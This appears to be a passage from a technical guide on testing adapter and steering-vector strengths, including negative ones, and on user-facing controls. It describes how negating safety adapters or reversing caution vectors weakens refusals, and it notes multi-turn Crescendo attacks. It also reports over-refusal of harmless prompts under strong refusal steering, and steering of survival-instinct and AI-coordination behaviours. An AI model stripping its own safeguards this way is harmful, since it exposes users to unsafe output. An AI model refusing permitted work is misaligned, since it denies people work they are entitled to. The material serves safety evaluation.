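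Needless refusals can go unnoticed in the same way. *LLM Safety Alignment*, by an individual who publishes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as LickyArc, documents a summer project on refusal training. One adapter for Llama 3.1 8B had the best raw safety score in the project, with 0.4% of its answers unsafe. But it gave only 35 different replies to 550 prompts, and it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones no better than chance.

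General ability needs more than one test, since an adapter can hurt coding far more than general knowledge, as the constitutional adapter did.

The unsafe-response rate depends on how the tester scores the replies. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored replies by searching for typical refusal phrases. When they gave the pre-trained Llama 2 the chat model's prompt format, it repeated the safety instructions built into that format, and the scorer counted these repetitions as refusals. This mistake makes the starting model look safer than it is. It is most likely near strength 0, where that model may not handle the chat format.

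The same study is a good reason to test many strengths. Peng and colleagues moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions, in 20 steps, and tried 80 harmful prompts at each step. Close to the original weights, the models stayed about as safe as before. Further out, safety collapsed almost all at once, while general ability declined gradually and the text stayed fluent. The researchers call the safe region a "safety basin". A tester who tries only two or three strengths could miss its edge, and checking fluency or ability would give little warning. In *LARA* (2026), for example, perplexity moved steadily from the starting model's value to the trained model's as adapter strength went from 0 to 1, but such a smooth curve is weak evidence about refusals.

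An adapter does not move the weights in a random direction, though. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models stayed safe under much larger weight changes along the direction from an unaligned model to its aligned version than along the direction of harmful training. Safety may therefore change more gradually across an adapter's range than the random directions suggest, but the developer has to measure it to know.

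### One sweep from −1 to 1

LickyArc also tested a few strengths, including a negative one. It started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small safety-tuned chat model, and trained it on harmless medical exam questions. After this training, the unsafe-response rate on 550 harmful prompts, as judged by a larger Qwen model, rose from 0.0473 to 0.2127.

To repair the damage, LickyArc used a method called RESTA, from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*. It takes the weights of the original safe model, subtracts those of a deliberately unsafe copy, and adds the difference, called a safety vector, to the damaged model:

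θ_repaired = θ_medical + α(θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

| Strength α | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe-response rate | 0.6473 | 0.2127 | 0.1909 | 0.1855 | 0.3636 |
| Unsafe answers out of 550 | 356 | 117 | 105 | 102 | 200 |

Without the safety vector, the damaged model gave 117 unsafe answers. Negating the vector tripled that number, so negation can be much worse than removal. Adding the vector at full strength produced 200 unsafe answers, which is also worse than leaving it out, so increasing the strength of a safety vector does not always make a model safer.

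Those two results exceed sampling error, but the improvements at 0.25 and 0.5 do not. The larger improvement is 15 prompts, or 2.7 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 5 points either way if the two runs are treated as independent samples. LickyArc also points out that the project used one judge and one training seed, and that the best strength was chosen using the same prompts as the reported score.

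At full strength, unsafe answers rose by 71% after the repair, but a check on medical ability would not have caught this. The medical score, which measures overlap with reference answers, went from 0.4573 to 0.4656.

LickyArc's explanation is that the full vector, which was about as large as the whole medical update, removed something that refusal depends on. This is plausible but untested. Testing a random vector of the same size would help show whether the direction or just the size of the change was responsible.

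Bhardwaj and colleagues scaled RESTA's safety vector by 0.5, although the model card says that RESTA, as usually written, has no strength setting. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five ordinary tasks with LoRA, which raised its average unsafe-response rate on 550 harmful questions from 2.2% to 33.6%. The safety vector brought the rate down to 13.2%. GPT-4 judged the replies, and the researchers left out those it declined to assess. When they varied the strength for the model trained on Chinese instructions, safety kept improving up to a strength of 1 and reached the original model's level, with little loss of task performance.

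The highest safe setting depends on the component and on the model that receives it, so LickyArc's downturn between 0.5 and 1 is not a general rule. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that strengths above 1 can make safety-tuned models even safer, and the constitutional adapter resisted more attacks as its strength rose to 1.25. *SafeMERGE* (2025) repeated the RESTA method only at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5, so its results don't show where a downturn begins.

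### What subtraction does to the rest of the model

LickyArc's result at −1 is weak evidence about what happens when someone negates an ordinary safety adapter. LickyArc's safety vector is the safe model minus an unsafe copy, so subtracting it is the same as adding the training that made the copy unsafe. Negating an ordinary safety adapter reverses training in refusal, which may be quite different. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of change in Llama-2-7B and found them almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, where 1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite one.

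In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a LoRA to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, and then negated it. The negated version produced explicit images from a prompt that did not ask for nudity. They compared it with the starting model, which had no safety LoRA, so the examples suggest that negating the LoRA makes explicit images more likely than removing it does. But the researchers did not measure how often this happened or whether image quality suffered.

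Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Emulated Disalignment* that reversing the effect of safety tuning made older open language models more harmful than their untuned versions.

The danger of a negated model depends partly on what else the subtraction breaks. A model that answers every harmful request with nonsense is less dangerous than one that answers competently. LickyArc's card gives no medical score at −1, so the sweep doesn't show whether the model stays competent there. The best measurements of such damage come from work on image classifiers and robots, in which researchers subtract one skill and test the others.

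In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) subtracted task vectors at full strength from several image-and-text models. Average accuracy on the removed task fell by 30.1 points, from 58.3% to 28.2%. Accuracy also fell by 13.4 points on one control, CIFAR-100, but by only 1.6 on another, ImageNet. Ilharco and colleagues had used ImageNet as their control, so their subtraction may have done more damage than they measured. Park and Cho's alternative, which edits the model's final layer, lowered accuracy by 36.3 points on the removed task and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. When they pushed a version of it past a strength of 1, accuracy on the removed task and the controls fell together, so the extra strength was just degrading the model.

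Robot control is a harsher test because a small early error can ruin the rest of a movement. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted single skills, such as opening a drawer, from models that control a simulated robot arm. With OpenVLA-7B, success on three target skills fell to 0%, while success on the unrelated tasks averaged 50.8%. That average somewhat exaggerates the damage because three of its twelve measurements involve a task that the unedited model completed only 10% of the time.

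The main experiment covered ten skills in a smaller model. At a strength of 1, five skills could go while the others partly survived, three resisted removal, and two took every other skill down with them. The researchers then chose a strength for each of the five removable skills and tested it from new starting positions:

| Removed skill | Strength | Successes in 20 attempts | Success kept on the other nine skills |
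| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.75 | 0 | 78% |
| Second | 1.0 | 0 | 65% |
| Third | 1.0 | 0 | 48% |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 0 | 65% |
| Fifth | 1.25 | 0 | 4% |

The last column averages 52%. A tester who looked only at the removed skill would have called all five robot edits a complete success. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) applies a common rule for subtraction, which is to keep at least 95% of performance on a control task, and all five edits fall far short of it.

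Small changes in strength had large effects. For the first skill, lowering the strength from 1.0 to 0.75 kept success on that skill at 0% and raised average success on three of the other skills from 38% to about 75%. At 1.5, the robot failed at everything. Subtracting the first skill's vector cut success on that skill to 0%, but adding the same vector also lowered success, to 50%.

Similarity between task vectors did not predict the damage. The 2026 survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* explains that adding task vectors works best when they point in nearly unrelated directions, because they interfere less. The robot skills' task vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.011, yet removing one skill still broke others. Comparing weights therefore can't replace testing the model's behaviour.

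Subtraction also does not necessarily erase a skill. After 250 steps of retraining, the model with the first skill removed was back to 85% success, while a model that had never learned the skill was still at 0%. Wang and colleagues tested this on one skill with one seed, and conclude that subtraction probably masks the skill. If the same is true of refusals, much of the safety training would be recoverable after negating a safety adapter, but these results do not show that.

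For each edit, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting:

- the raw number of successes on the target and on every control
- the average and the worst control
- which trials served to choose the strength and which to evaluate it

For a safety adapter, the target is the unsafe-response rate and the controls are harmless requests, ability tests and fluency. (Reversing a steering vector needs tests of its own.)

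### Deciding which settings pass

After a sweep, the developer still has to decide which strengths to allow. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) describes a cautious rule for adapters in general. The researchers test strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on reserved calibration examples. For each strength, they estimate how often the adapter makes the model regress, using the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the measured rate. They widen the interval to account for the four comparisons. A strength passes only if the estimates for it and every smaller strength tested are below 10%. The rule picks the largest strength that passes, or 0 if none does.

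On 24 trained models, the rule selected full strength 17 times, 0.75 six times and 0.5 once. Average performance was 8 points higher than that of the starting models but only 0.38 points higher than with a fixed strength of 0.75, which is within the margin of error. The rule reduced the regression the researchers observed but did not meet their stricter standard for risk.

The rule would need to be reversed for safety tuning. Applied to LickyArc's sweep with a 10% limit on unsafe answers, it would reject every strength and fall back to 0, the damaged model that the vector was supposed to repair. With a safety component, 0 is usually the least protected setting in the permitted range. The sensible starting point is the full-strength model, provided that it passes its own tests. The developer can then work downwards and stop at the first setting that fails. Settings above 1 need to be tested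 in the same way, working upwards.

The number of prompts limits how strict the standard can be. LickyArc's original model gave 26 unsafe answers to 550 prompts, a rate of 4.7%. The same kind of interval, with the same allowance for four comparisons, has an upper bound of about 7.2%. That model would pass a 10% limit but fail a 5% one, even though its measured rate is below 5%. A developer who wants to meet the 5% limit needs a safer model or more prompts.

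### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. LickyArc's sweep used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Bhardwaj and colleagues worked at the 7-billion-parameter scale and say they would have liked to test Llama-2-70B.

At least one early result was weaker on a larger, newer model. Subtracting a toxic task vector worked well on GPT-2, but *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that on Llama-2-7B, plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers attribute this to a component that the toxic vector shares with the vectors for other tasks, and removing that component first gave better results. By analogy, plain negation of a safety adapter might damage a large model's abilities as well as its refusals, while a more precise edit might leave the abilities intact.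 Peng and colleagues found that larger models had wider safety basins, which is mildly reassuring about small changes to the weights but less so about running an adapter at strength −1, a change that is deliberate rather than random and may be large.

The numbers probably won't hold for a current large model, and neither will the shape of any one curve. The case for testing on both sides of 0 and 1 is more likely to hold, because it depends only on the possibility of a bad surprise, and surprises turned up in language models, image models and robots. The tests also take little compute compared with training, because each extra setting needs only one more round of evaluation.

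## Testing a steering vector in both directions

Reversing a steering vector is as easy as negating an adapter, because the developer only changes a plus sign to a minus. For some traits, the developer can use the two directions as a two-ended control, such as one meant to run from "casual" to "formal". For others, one direction has little effect, or both push the model the same way.

### Averaging pairs of examples

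To build a formality control, a developer could write pairs of texts that differ only in tone, such as "Could you please send the report?" and "send me that report, yeah?" The developer runs both through the model and records the activations at one layer. Within each pair, they subtract the casual activation from the formal one, and then they average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(formal) − a(casual)]

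N is the number of pairs and a is the activation for each text. Differences in subject or length should roughly cancel, leaving whatever difference the pairs have in common. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* introduced this method, called contrastive activation addition. The paper used two copies of each multiple-choice question and added a different answer letter to each copy, so the two texts in a pair differed by one letter. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

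Adding a steering vector v may fail to strengthen a trait even when subtracting v produces the opposite trait. Suppose an activation is just two numbers. Formal texts average (3, 1) and casual ones (1, 2), so v, the difference, is (2, −1). A chat assistant is usually fairly formal already, so suppose its ordinary replies also average (3, 1). Subtracting v moves them to (1, 2), the average of the casual examples. Adding v moves them just as far, to (5, 0), where there were no examples. The network's later layers have processed activations like (1, 2), but perhaps none like (5, 0).

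### How even the two ends are

The original experiments already showed some unevenness. These are results for Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 new multiple-choice questions per behaviour, where each score is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting correction by people | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
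| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In the third row, adding the vector moved the score by 0.17, and subtracting it moved the score by only 0.02. The lower half of a slider with evenly spaced marks would therefore have almost no effect. Sycophancy fell slightly in both directions, although a drop of 0.03 on 50 questions may be noise. When the researchers added the refusal vector to their fine-tuned copy of the smaller Llama 2 model, its refusal score fell, so a vector needs to be tested again whenever the model changes.

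Steering changes formality itself fairly predictably. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) describes steering towards informal language using features found inside the model instead of averaged pairs. As the steering strength rose, formality scores fell in English, Hebrew and Russian, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.64. Squaring those figures suggests that the strength setting accounts for about 40% of the variation in formality. The trend is clear over many replies, but a user who moves the slider one notch may see no difference in the next reply.

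*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) controlled what kind of question a model asks about a topic, for example about causes, evidence or alternatives. For four of the seven kinds, more than 90% of the questions were of the intended kind at the best setting, though fluency fell at high strengths. The control is useful, but its minus end has no sensible label because a question about causes has no natural opposite.

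Even vectors for plain opposites need testing in both directions. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes tests of vectors for indoor and outdoor, large and small, and fast and slow. The researchers asked the model to pick one word of each pair, and compared its preference at +1 and at −1 with its preference without steering. Most of the vectors worked in most cases, but some failed to move the choice in the intended direction. Each direction should be compared with the unsteered model, because a large difference between the two ends can hide a failure at one of them. If a formality score is 20 at −1, 90 without steering and 90 at +1, the ends differ by 70 points although steering at +1 has no effect.

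### Vectors that steer backwards

A steering vector can also work on average but fail on many individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. Someone using a formality slider sees individual replies, so the share of replies that shift in the wrong direction matters as much as the average.

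If the differences within the training pairs point in many directions, steering may fail because their average represents few of them well. Researchers can check this before the model writes anything. Braun and colleagues found that vectors steered better when those differences agreed, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes steering failures to this poor approximation. The distance between the two groups of examples is a less certain guide. Braun and colleagues found that better-separated examples made steering easier, but Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045).

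A vector can detect a trait almost perfectly and still steer the model away from it, much as medicine bottles in a house are good evidence that someone there is ill, but bringing in more does not make people ill. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for such vectors across three models and five behaviours. They gave a separate vector to each attention head, a unit within a layer that draws information from earlier text. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.97 for detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet wealth-seeking fell steadily as the vector's strength rose.

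In each of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the researchers selected three inverted vectors and three ordinary ones, then retested all 90 on new questions. The inverted vectors were strong detectors but mostly kept their backward effect. Because the researchers searched for inverted vectors, the results show that they occur in a range of models, but not how common they are.

Torop and colleagues also found a partial test for inverted vectors. Adding an ordinary vector to one head makes later heads respond as though the trait were present, while adding an inverted one makes them respond as though it were absent. Checking for this difference classified 82% of the 90 vectors correctly without generating any text. They then modified a standard method that steers many heads at once, flipping the sign of each vector the test classified as inverted. Results improved in 27 of 30 experiments,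 by between 0.9% and 138%, and the three exceptions were all on Qwen. Because the test misclassifies about one vector in five, it is useful for flagging vectors that may be inverted but can't replace measuring what the model writes.

Vectors for whole layers can also have the wrong sign. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) built them for four aims: positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies and refusal of harmful requests. They report that the vectors for all but sentiment had the wrong sign at most layers, though not in every model. Some of this evidence is weak, because several of the shifts they quote are below 0.03 in probability and they measured them on the first word of the reply. For refusal that word was "I", which can also start a helpful answer.

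Their results on complete replies are harder to dismiss:

| Harmful requests refused (%) | No steering | Standard vector for stronger refusal | Vector after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 36–44 | 88–98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 24–52 | 74–76 |

A developer who labelled the plus end of the standard vector "more cautious" would have shipped a control that made both models less cautious. The researchers scored 50 replies per condition, enough to rule out chance as the cause of the larger drops. But they built each vector from only 20 pairs, and one built from several hundred might have worked better.

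Swapping the labels would not have solved the problem. In one test on Qwen, the flipped vector gave a refusal rate of 68%, still below the 78% without steering. Azizi and colleagues attribute the problem to the 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length that lies along "sharp" directions, where a tiny change of either sign causes large, erratic changes in the output. Their correction removes only that part. It beat the standard vector in all 25 conditions they tested, and the flipped one by 23 to 38 percentage points in the four refusal conditions where the standard vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

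### How far each end can go

Even a vector with the right sign is useful only at strengths that leave the model able to do its job. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured this range of strengths for seven behaviours, in both directions, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which gave 56 cases. In each case, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the performance loss on each of three ability tests within a set limit, allowing for sampling error. Raj then tested that fixed strength on new questions. It passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

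| Permitted loss of ability | Cases with a setting other than zero | Settings that passed on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest budget, 23 of the 24 settings changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within budget. Raj notes that wide confidence intervals may explain some of those failures. Allowing a loss of 5 points instead of 3 gained very little.

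The budget protected only the abilities it covered. With settings chosen for the 3-point budget, scores on school mathematics, which was not one of the three tests, fell by an average of 10 points. (The mathematics test had just 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 individual drops were clearly more than chance.)

All of these behaviour scores came from multiple-choice questions. Raj also had the models write free answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and an AI judge rated the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which model or setting had produced them:

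| Behaviour in free text | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy vector could both raise and lower its trait. The refusal vector lowered refusal but did not raise it. The hallucination vector increased invention whichever way Raj applied it, so a slider from "factual" to "imaginative" built on it would have been most factual in the middle. Raj used few prompts and did not check the judge against human ratings, but these results are a strong reason to test a control on the kind of text that users will get.

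### Steering compared with asking

For a trait like formality, the obvious alternative to steering is to ask for it in the prompt. Bas and Novak compared the two approaches on 50 behaviours. Steering averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance (how well a reply stayed on the question), while prompting scored 78.6 and 82.4 on the two models they tried. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Those averages cover all their trials, so they may overstate how much steering at a well-chosen strength reduces relevance and coherence.

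The gap also depended on the trait. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting at expressing personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 on the same model) but much lower at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. On style, steering handled double spacing well but was worse than a written instruction at capital letters.

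*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a similar result from a broader comparison of methods. No activation-steering method balanced effect and side effects better than prompting on either of the two models tested. A developer who wants a formality control should therefore start with a prompt and switch to a vector only if it does something the prompt can't.

Strengthening refusal can have especially serious side effects. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study by Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI, strengthened refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Instead of adding an averaged vector, the researchers found a feature linked to refusal and held it at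 a high value while the model ran.

| Phi-3 Mini (%) | No steering | Safety instructions in the prompt | Refusal feature, moderate | Refusal feature, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
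| School mathematics, GSM8K | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Despite the good results in the top row, the model at the high setting refused two thirds of harmless prompts and lost more than half of its mathematics score. Its general knowledge score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It did not refuse the test questions, so the lower scores reflect a real loss of ability. The high setting was only a fifth above the moderate one, which leaves little room for error in choosing a maximum. Written safety instructions stopped fewer single harmful prompts than steering did, but they worked better against the multi-turn Crescendo attacks and caused almost no loss of ability.

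### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere automated the averaging method for character traits such as sycophancy, producing "persona vectors". The developer supplies a description of the trait. The model then receives five pairs of instructions, one in each pair to show the trait and the other to avoid it, and answers 20 questions under each instruction, giving 200 replies to average. Lambert describes using persona vectors to monitor a model's character and, at negative strength, to suppress traits that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

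The original work concentrated on suppression. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested both directions for six traits on two models. Coherence broke down in both directions, but sooner and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. They attribute this to amplification pushing the model towards text unlike anything it normally writes, much like the move to (5, 0) in the toy example. The safe maximum may therefore differ in each direction, and a slider that runs equally far both ways could be too strong at one end.

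MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the writing incoherent. In Phi-3 Mini, however, MMLU scores collapsed. A multiple-choice test can detect a loss of knowledge, but because each answer is a single letter, it may not detect that a model can no longer write a paragraph. Izawa and colleagues reduced the loss of coherence by steering three attention heads instead of the whole layer.

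Steering in the positive direction does little for some traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to strengthen 53 traits in two models. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits responded, while 24, including patience and gentleness, were already so strong that steering added little. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, only 18 responded. The researchers conclude that traits do not work much like sliders, but they did not systematically test negative strengths, which have the most room to change a trait that is already strong.

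Zeng and colleagues also applied two vectors at once in Qwen3-8B, testing every pair of 19 general traits. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits became markedly weaker than when each was steered alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which both traits responded well to steering separately, so testing each vector alone can miss this problem.

The side effects can also involve safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a different use of the vectors. The developer adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights, and removes the vector afterward. When they did this for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the model still hallucinated heavily. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened refusal,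 and the vector may have prevented much of that damage.

The safety tests gave mixed results for the sycophancy vector. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench results did not change overall and another test showed a small improvement, but the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that the model answered rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores stayed nearly flat throughout. These results come from single training runs, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but a developer who had checked only HarmBench would have missed the increase on XSTest.

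### The opposite sign

Raj calls activation steering "inherently dual use", because it can reduce or amplify the same behaviour. As with an adapter, anyone who controls the model's activations can apply a caution vector with the opposite sign.

The unreliability described above offers little protection. A reversed vector may fail or spoil the writing, but in Raj's free-text test the refusal vector was better at reducing refusals than at increasing them. A developer should assume that a caution vector can also reduce caution until tests show otherwise, and should handle the file accordingly.

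### Before labelling the two ends

To test the formality slider, the developer should generate full replies to ordinary requests at several positive and several negative strengths, using prompts that weren't used to build the vector. Someone who doesn't know the settings should rate the replies. The developer should then compare each setting with the unsteered model, recording both the average change and how many replies moved the wrong way. A random vector of the same length serves as a control, as it does for an adapter.

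Even though the slider is meant to change only tone, it needs the same checks as an adapter on safety, needless refusals, ability and fluency, plus a relevance score. The ability tests should include written reasoning, and the safety tests should use more than one set of harmful prompts. If the product has other sliders, the developer has to test them together.

The results then determine what the labels can truthfully say:

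| Result compared with no steering | What to put on the control |
| --- | --- |
| One end is reliably more casual and the other more formal | "Casual" and "Formal", with each end stopping before quality drops |
| Only one end has a reliable effect | A one-way control that starts at "Off" |
| Both ends move the trait the same way | No two-ended control; rebuild the vector or use a prompt |
| Each end does the opposite of what the developer intended | No labels yet; correct the vector and repeat the tests |
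| The trait moves as intended, but refusals change too | No tone label until the developer has removed the effect on refusals |

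## Choosing which controls to give users

ChatGPT's users can adjust its tone, and developers who build on Google's Gemini can adjust its filters. Neither control gives access to the model's internals. A few research and hobby tools do, including sliders that can be set to negative values.

### Tone settings in ChatGPT

On 19 December 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users four "Characteristics" to adjust: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each can be set to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* links the launch to complaints about GPT-5.2's tone and to an earlier outcry when GPT-5 replaced the friendlier GPT-4o. A setting applies to the current chat and all new ones. It works alongside the user's own instructions, saved memories and a separate choice of "personality", such as Professional or Cynical.

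OpenAI discloses little about how the settings work. It promises "the same capabilities" in a different style on its help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, and says on its page about personalities that changing personality does not alter the safety rules. The Decoder, in *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, attributes to OpenAI a remark that the new options "likely" extend the custom instructions feature. If that is right, the settings change the prompt. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that they scale any weights.

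Tone and content are hard to separate, even in OpenAI's own sample replies to a request for job interview tips. The less warm reply recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, and the warmer one omits both. These are short samples for a help page, so they are weak evidence about the product, but they show that a tester should check whether changing the tone also changes the advice.

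One related setting was Nerdy, a ChatGPT personality that OpenAI retired in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), Nerdy combined a system prompt (standing instructions that go to the model before the user's message) with a training reward for the Nerdy style. The reward also happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

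During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Training for an optional setting had changed the replies to people who never chose it. A more harmful habit, such as agreeing with users, could spread in the same way. Comparing "More" with "Default" would not reveal it, because both would have the habit, so the tester also needs to compare them with the model from before that training.

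### Filter thresholds in Gemini

Google gives its safety controls to developers rather than to the people who use their apps. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Developers can set each one to Off, "Block few", "Block some" or "Block most", and Google's AI Studio shows these options as sliders. In Google's example, a developer writing video game dialogue might allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous.

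Google turns the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing "the model's inherent safety". Because off is the lowest setting, developers who change a filter can only add protection. The model keeps its trained refusals at every setting, and Google always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children. According to *Safety and content filters*, Google's guide for cloud customers, the fixed filters cover child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information.

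The "Block few" label in the Gemini API refers to how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. The cloud API uses both probability and severity by default, while the cloud console uses only probability, so the same threshold can block different things. Developers should set each threshold explicitly, because the cloud guide gives Off as the default for recent models in one place and the medium threshold as the default in another.

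Google restricts one cloud setting, BLOCK_NONE, to certain customers. This setting turns off blocking but still returns the filter's scores. The ordinary Off setting also turns off blocking but doesn't return scores, and Google doesn't mention a similar restriction on it. The restriction therefore seems to limit access to the scores more than access to unfiltered text.

The Gemini API usefully lets developers tell a blocked reply from a refusal. When a filter blocks something, the API returns an error with a reason code, whereas a refusal arrives as ordinary text. An app can pass that information on to its users.

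### Controls that reach inside the model

In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues introduced Concept Sliders for image generation, an early example of sliders that act on a model's internals. Each slider is a LoRA trained to change one attribute of an image, such as a person's age or smile, and the user adjusts its strength while the model generates the picture. To build a slider from pairs of images, the researchers trained both directions together, using a positive strength for one image in each pair and a negative strength for the other. The builder therefore chooses what a negative strength does, which is not the case with an ordinary safety adapter.

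Language models got a similar control through local software. In early 2024, Theia Vogel released repeng, a library for making steering vectors, which it calls "control vectors". Soon afterwards, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, added support for them. The user supplies a vector file and a number, positive or negative, that sets the vector's strength. The only protection left is whatever the model's training still provides at that strength.

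Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, put limits on its hosted platform, Ember, which let developers raise or lower the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a model. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024), the company argued that prompts tend to force all-or-nothing choices, while a feature can change by degrees. It imagined users moving sliders for communication style, and businesses adjusting features for ten kinds of customer instead of maintaining ten prompts.

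Bissell (2025), in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, demonstrated Ember on a case where a prompt had failed. Bissell gave a Llama model an email address and told it to keep the address confidential. The model agreed, then revealed the address when asked. It withheld the address after Bissell raised a feature for sensitive information by about 60%. Bissell showed only one conversation and did not measure how often the fix worked or what else it changed.

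According to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, the company removed features associated with harmful, explicit or malicious content before releasing Ember. It also filtered inputs and outputs, and let safety researchers request access to the removed features. Removing these features is a sensible precaution, but it can miss features with harmful effects that their labels don't describe. One model answered more unsafe prompts after training with Tang and colleagues' sycophancy vector, whose label suggests nothing dangerous. McGrath reports no tests of the features that remained in Ember. Goodfire also promoted steering as a way to have models engage in ways they had previously been unwilling to. It closed the demonstration interface and the API in February 2026 without giving a reason in its notice.

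*LoRA Lens Behavior Studio*, a 2026 demonstration on Hugging Face, lets users adjust a model's behaviour with a slider from −1 to +1. Its maker built 36 "behavior packs", each a LoRA made by comparing a target behaviour with the model's usual behaviour. The maker reports that moving the slider for one pack, Confident Clarity, changes sentence structure and hedging. Models express doubt by hedging, so a control that removes it could make wrong answers sound more certain. The maker describes the packs as "certified" on three families of models but gives no measurements for any slider setting.

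| Control | What it changes | Range | Who may move it | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Characteristics | Tone and formatting, by an undisclosed mechanism | Less, Default, More | Any user | Capabilities, according to OpenAI |
| Gemini thresholds | A filter | Four levels per category | The developer of an app | Trained refusals and child-safety blocks |
| Goodfire's Ember (closed) | Internal features | Up or down by degrees | Goodfire's customers | Filters, and a menu without harmful features |
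| Control vectors in llama.cpp | Activations | Any number, including negatives | Whoever runs the model | Nothing the user can't change |
| Concept Sliders | An image model's weights | Both directions by degrees | Whoever runs the model | Nothing the user can't change |
| *LoRA Lens Behavior Studio* | A language model's weights | −1 to +1 | Anyone using the demonstration | The limits of the slider |

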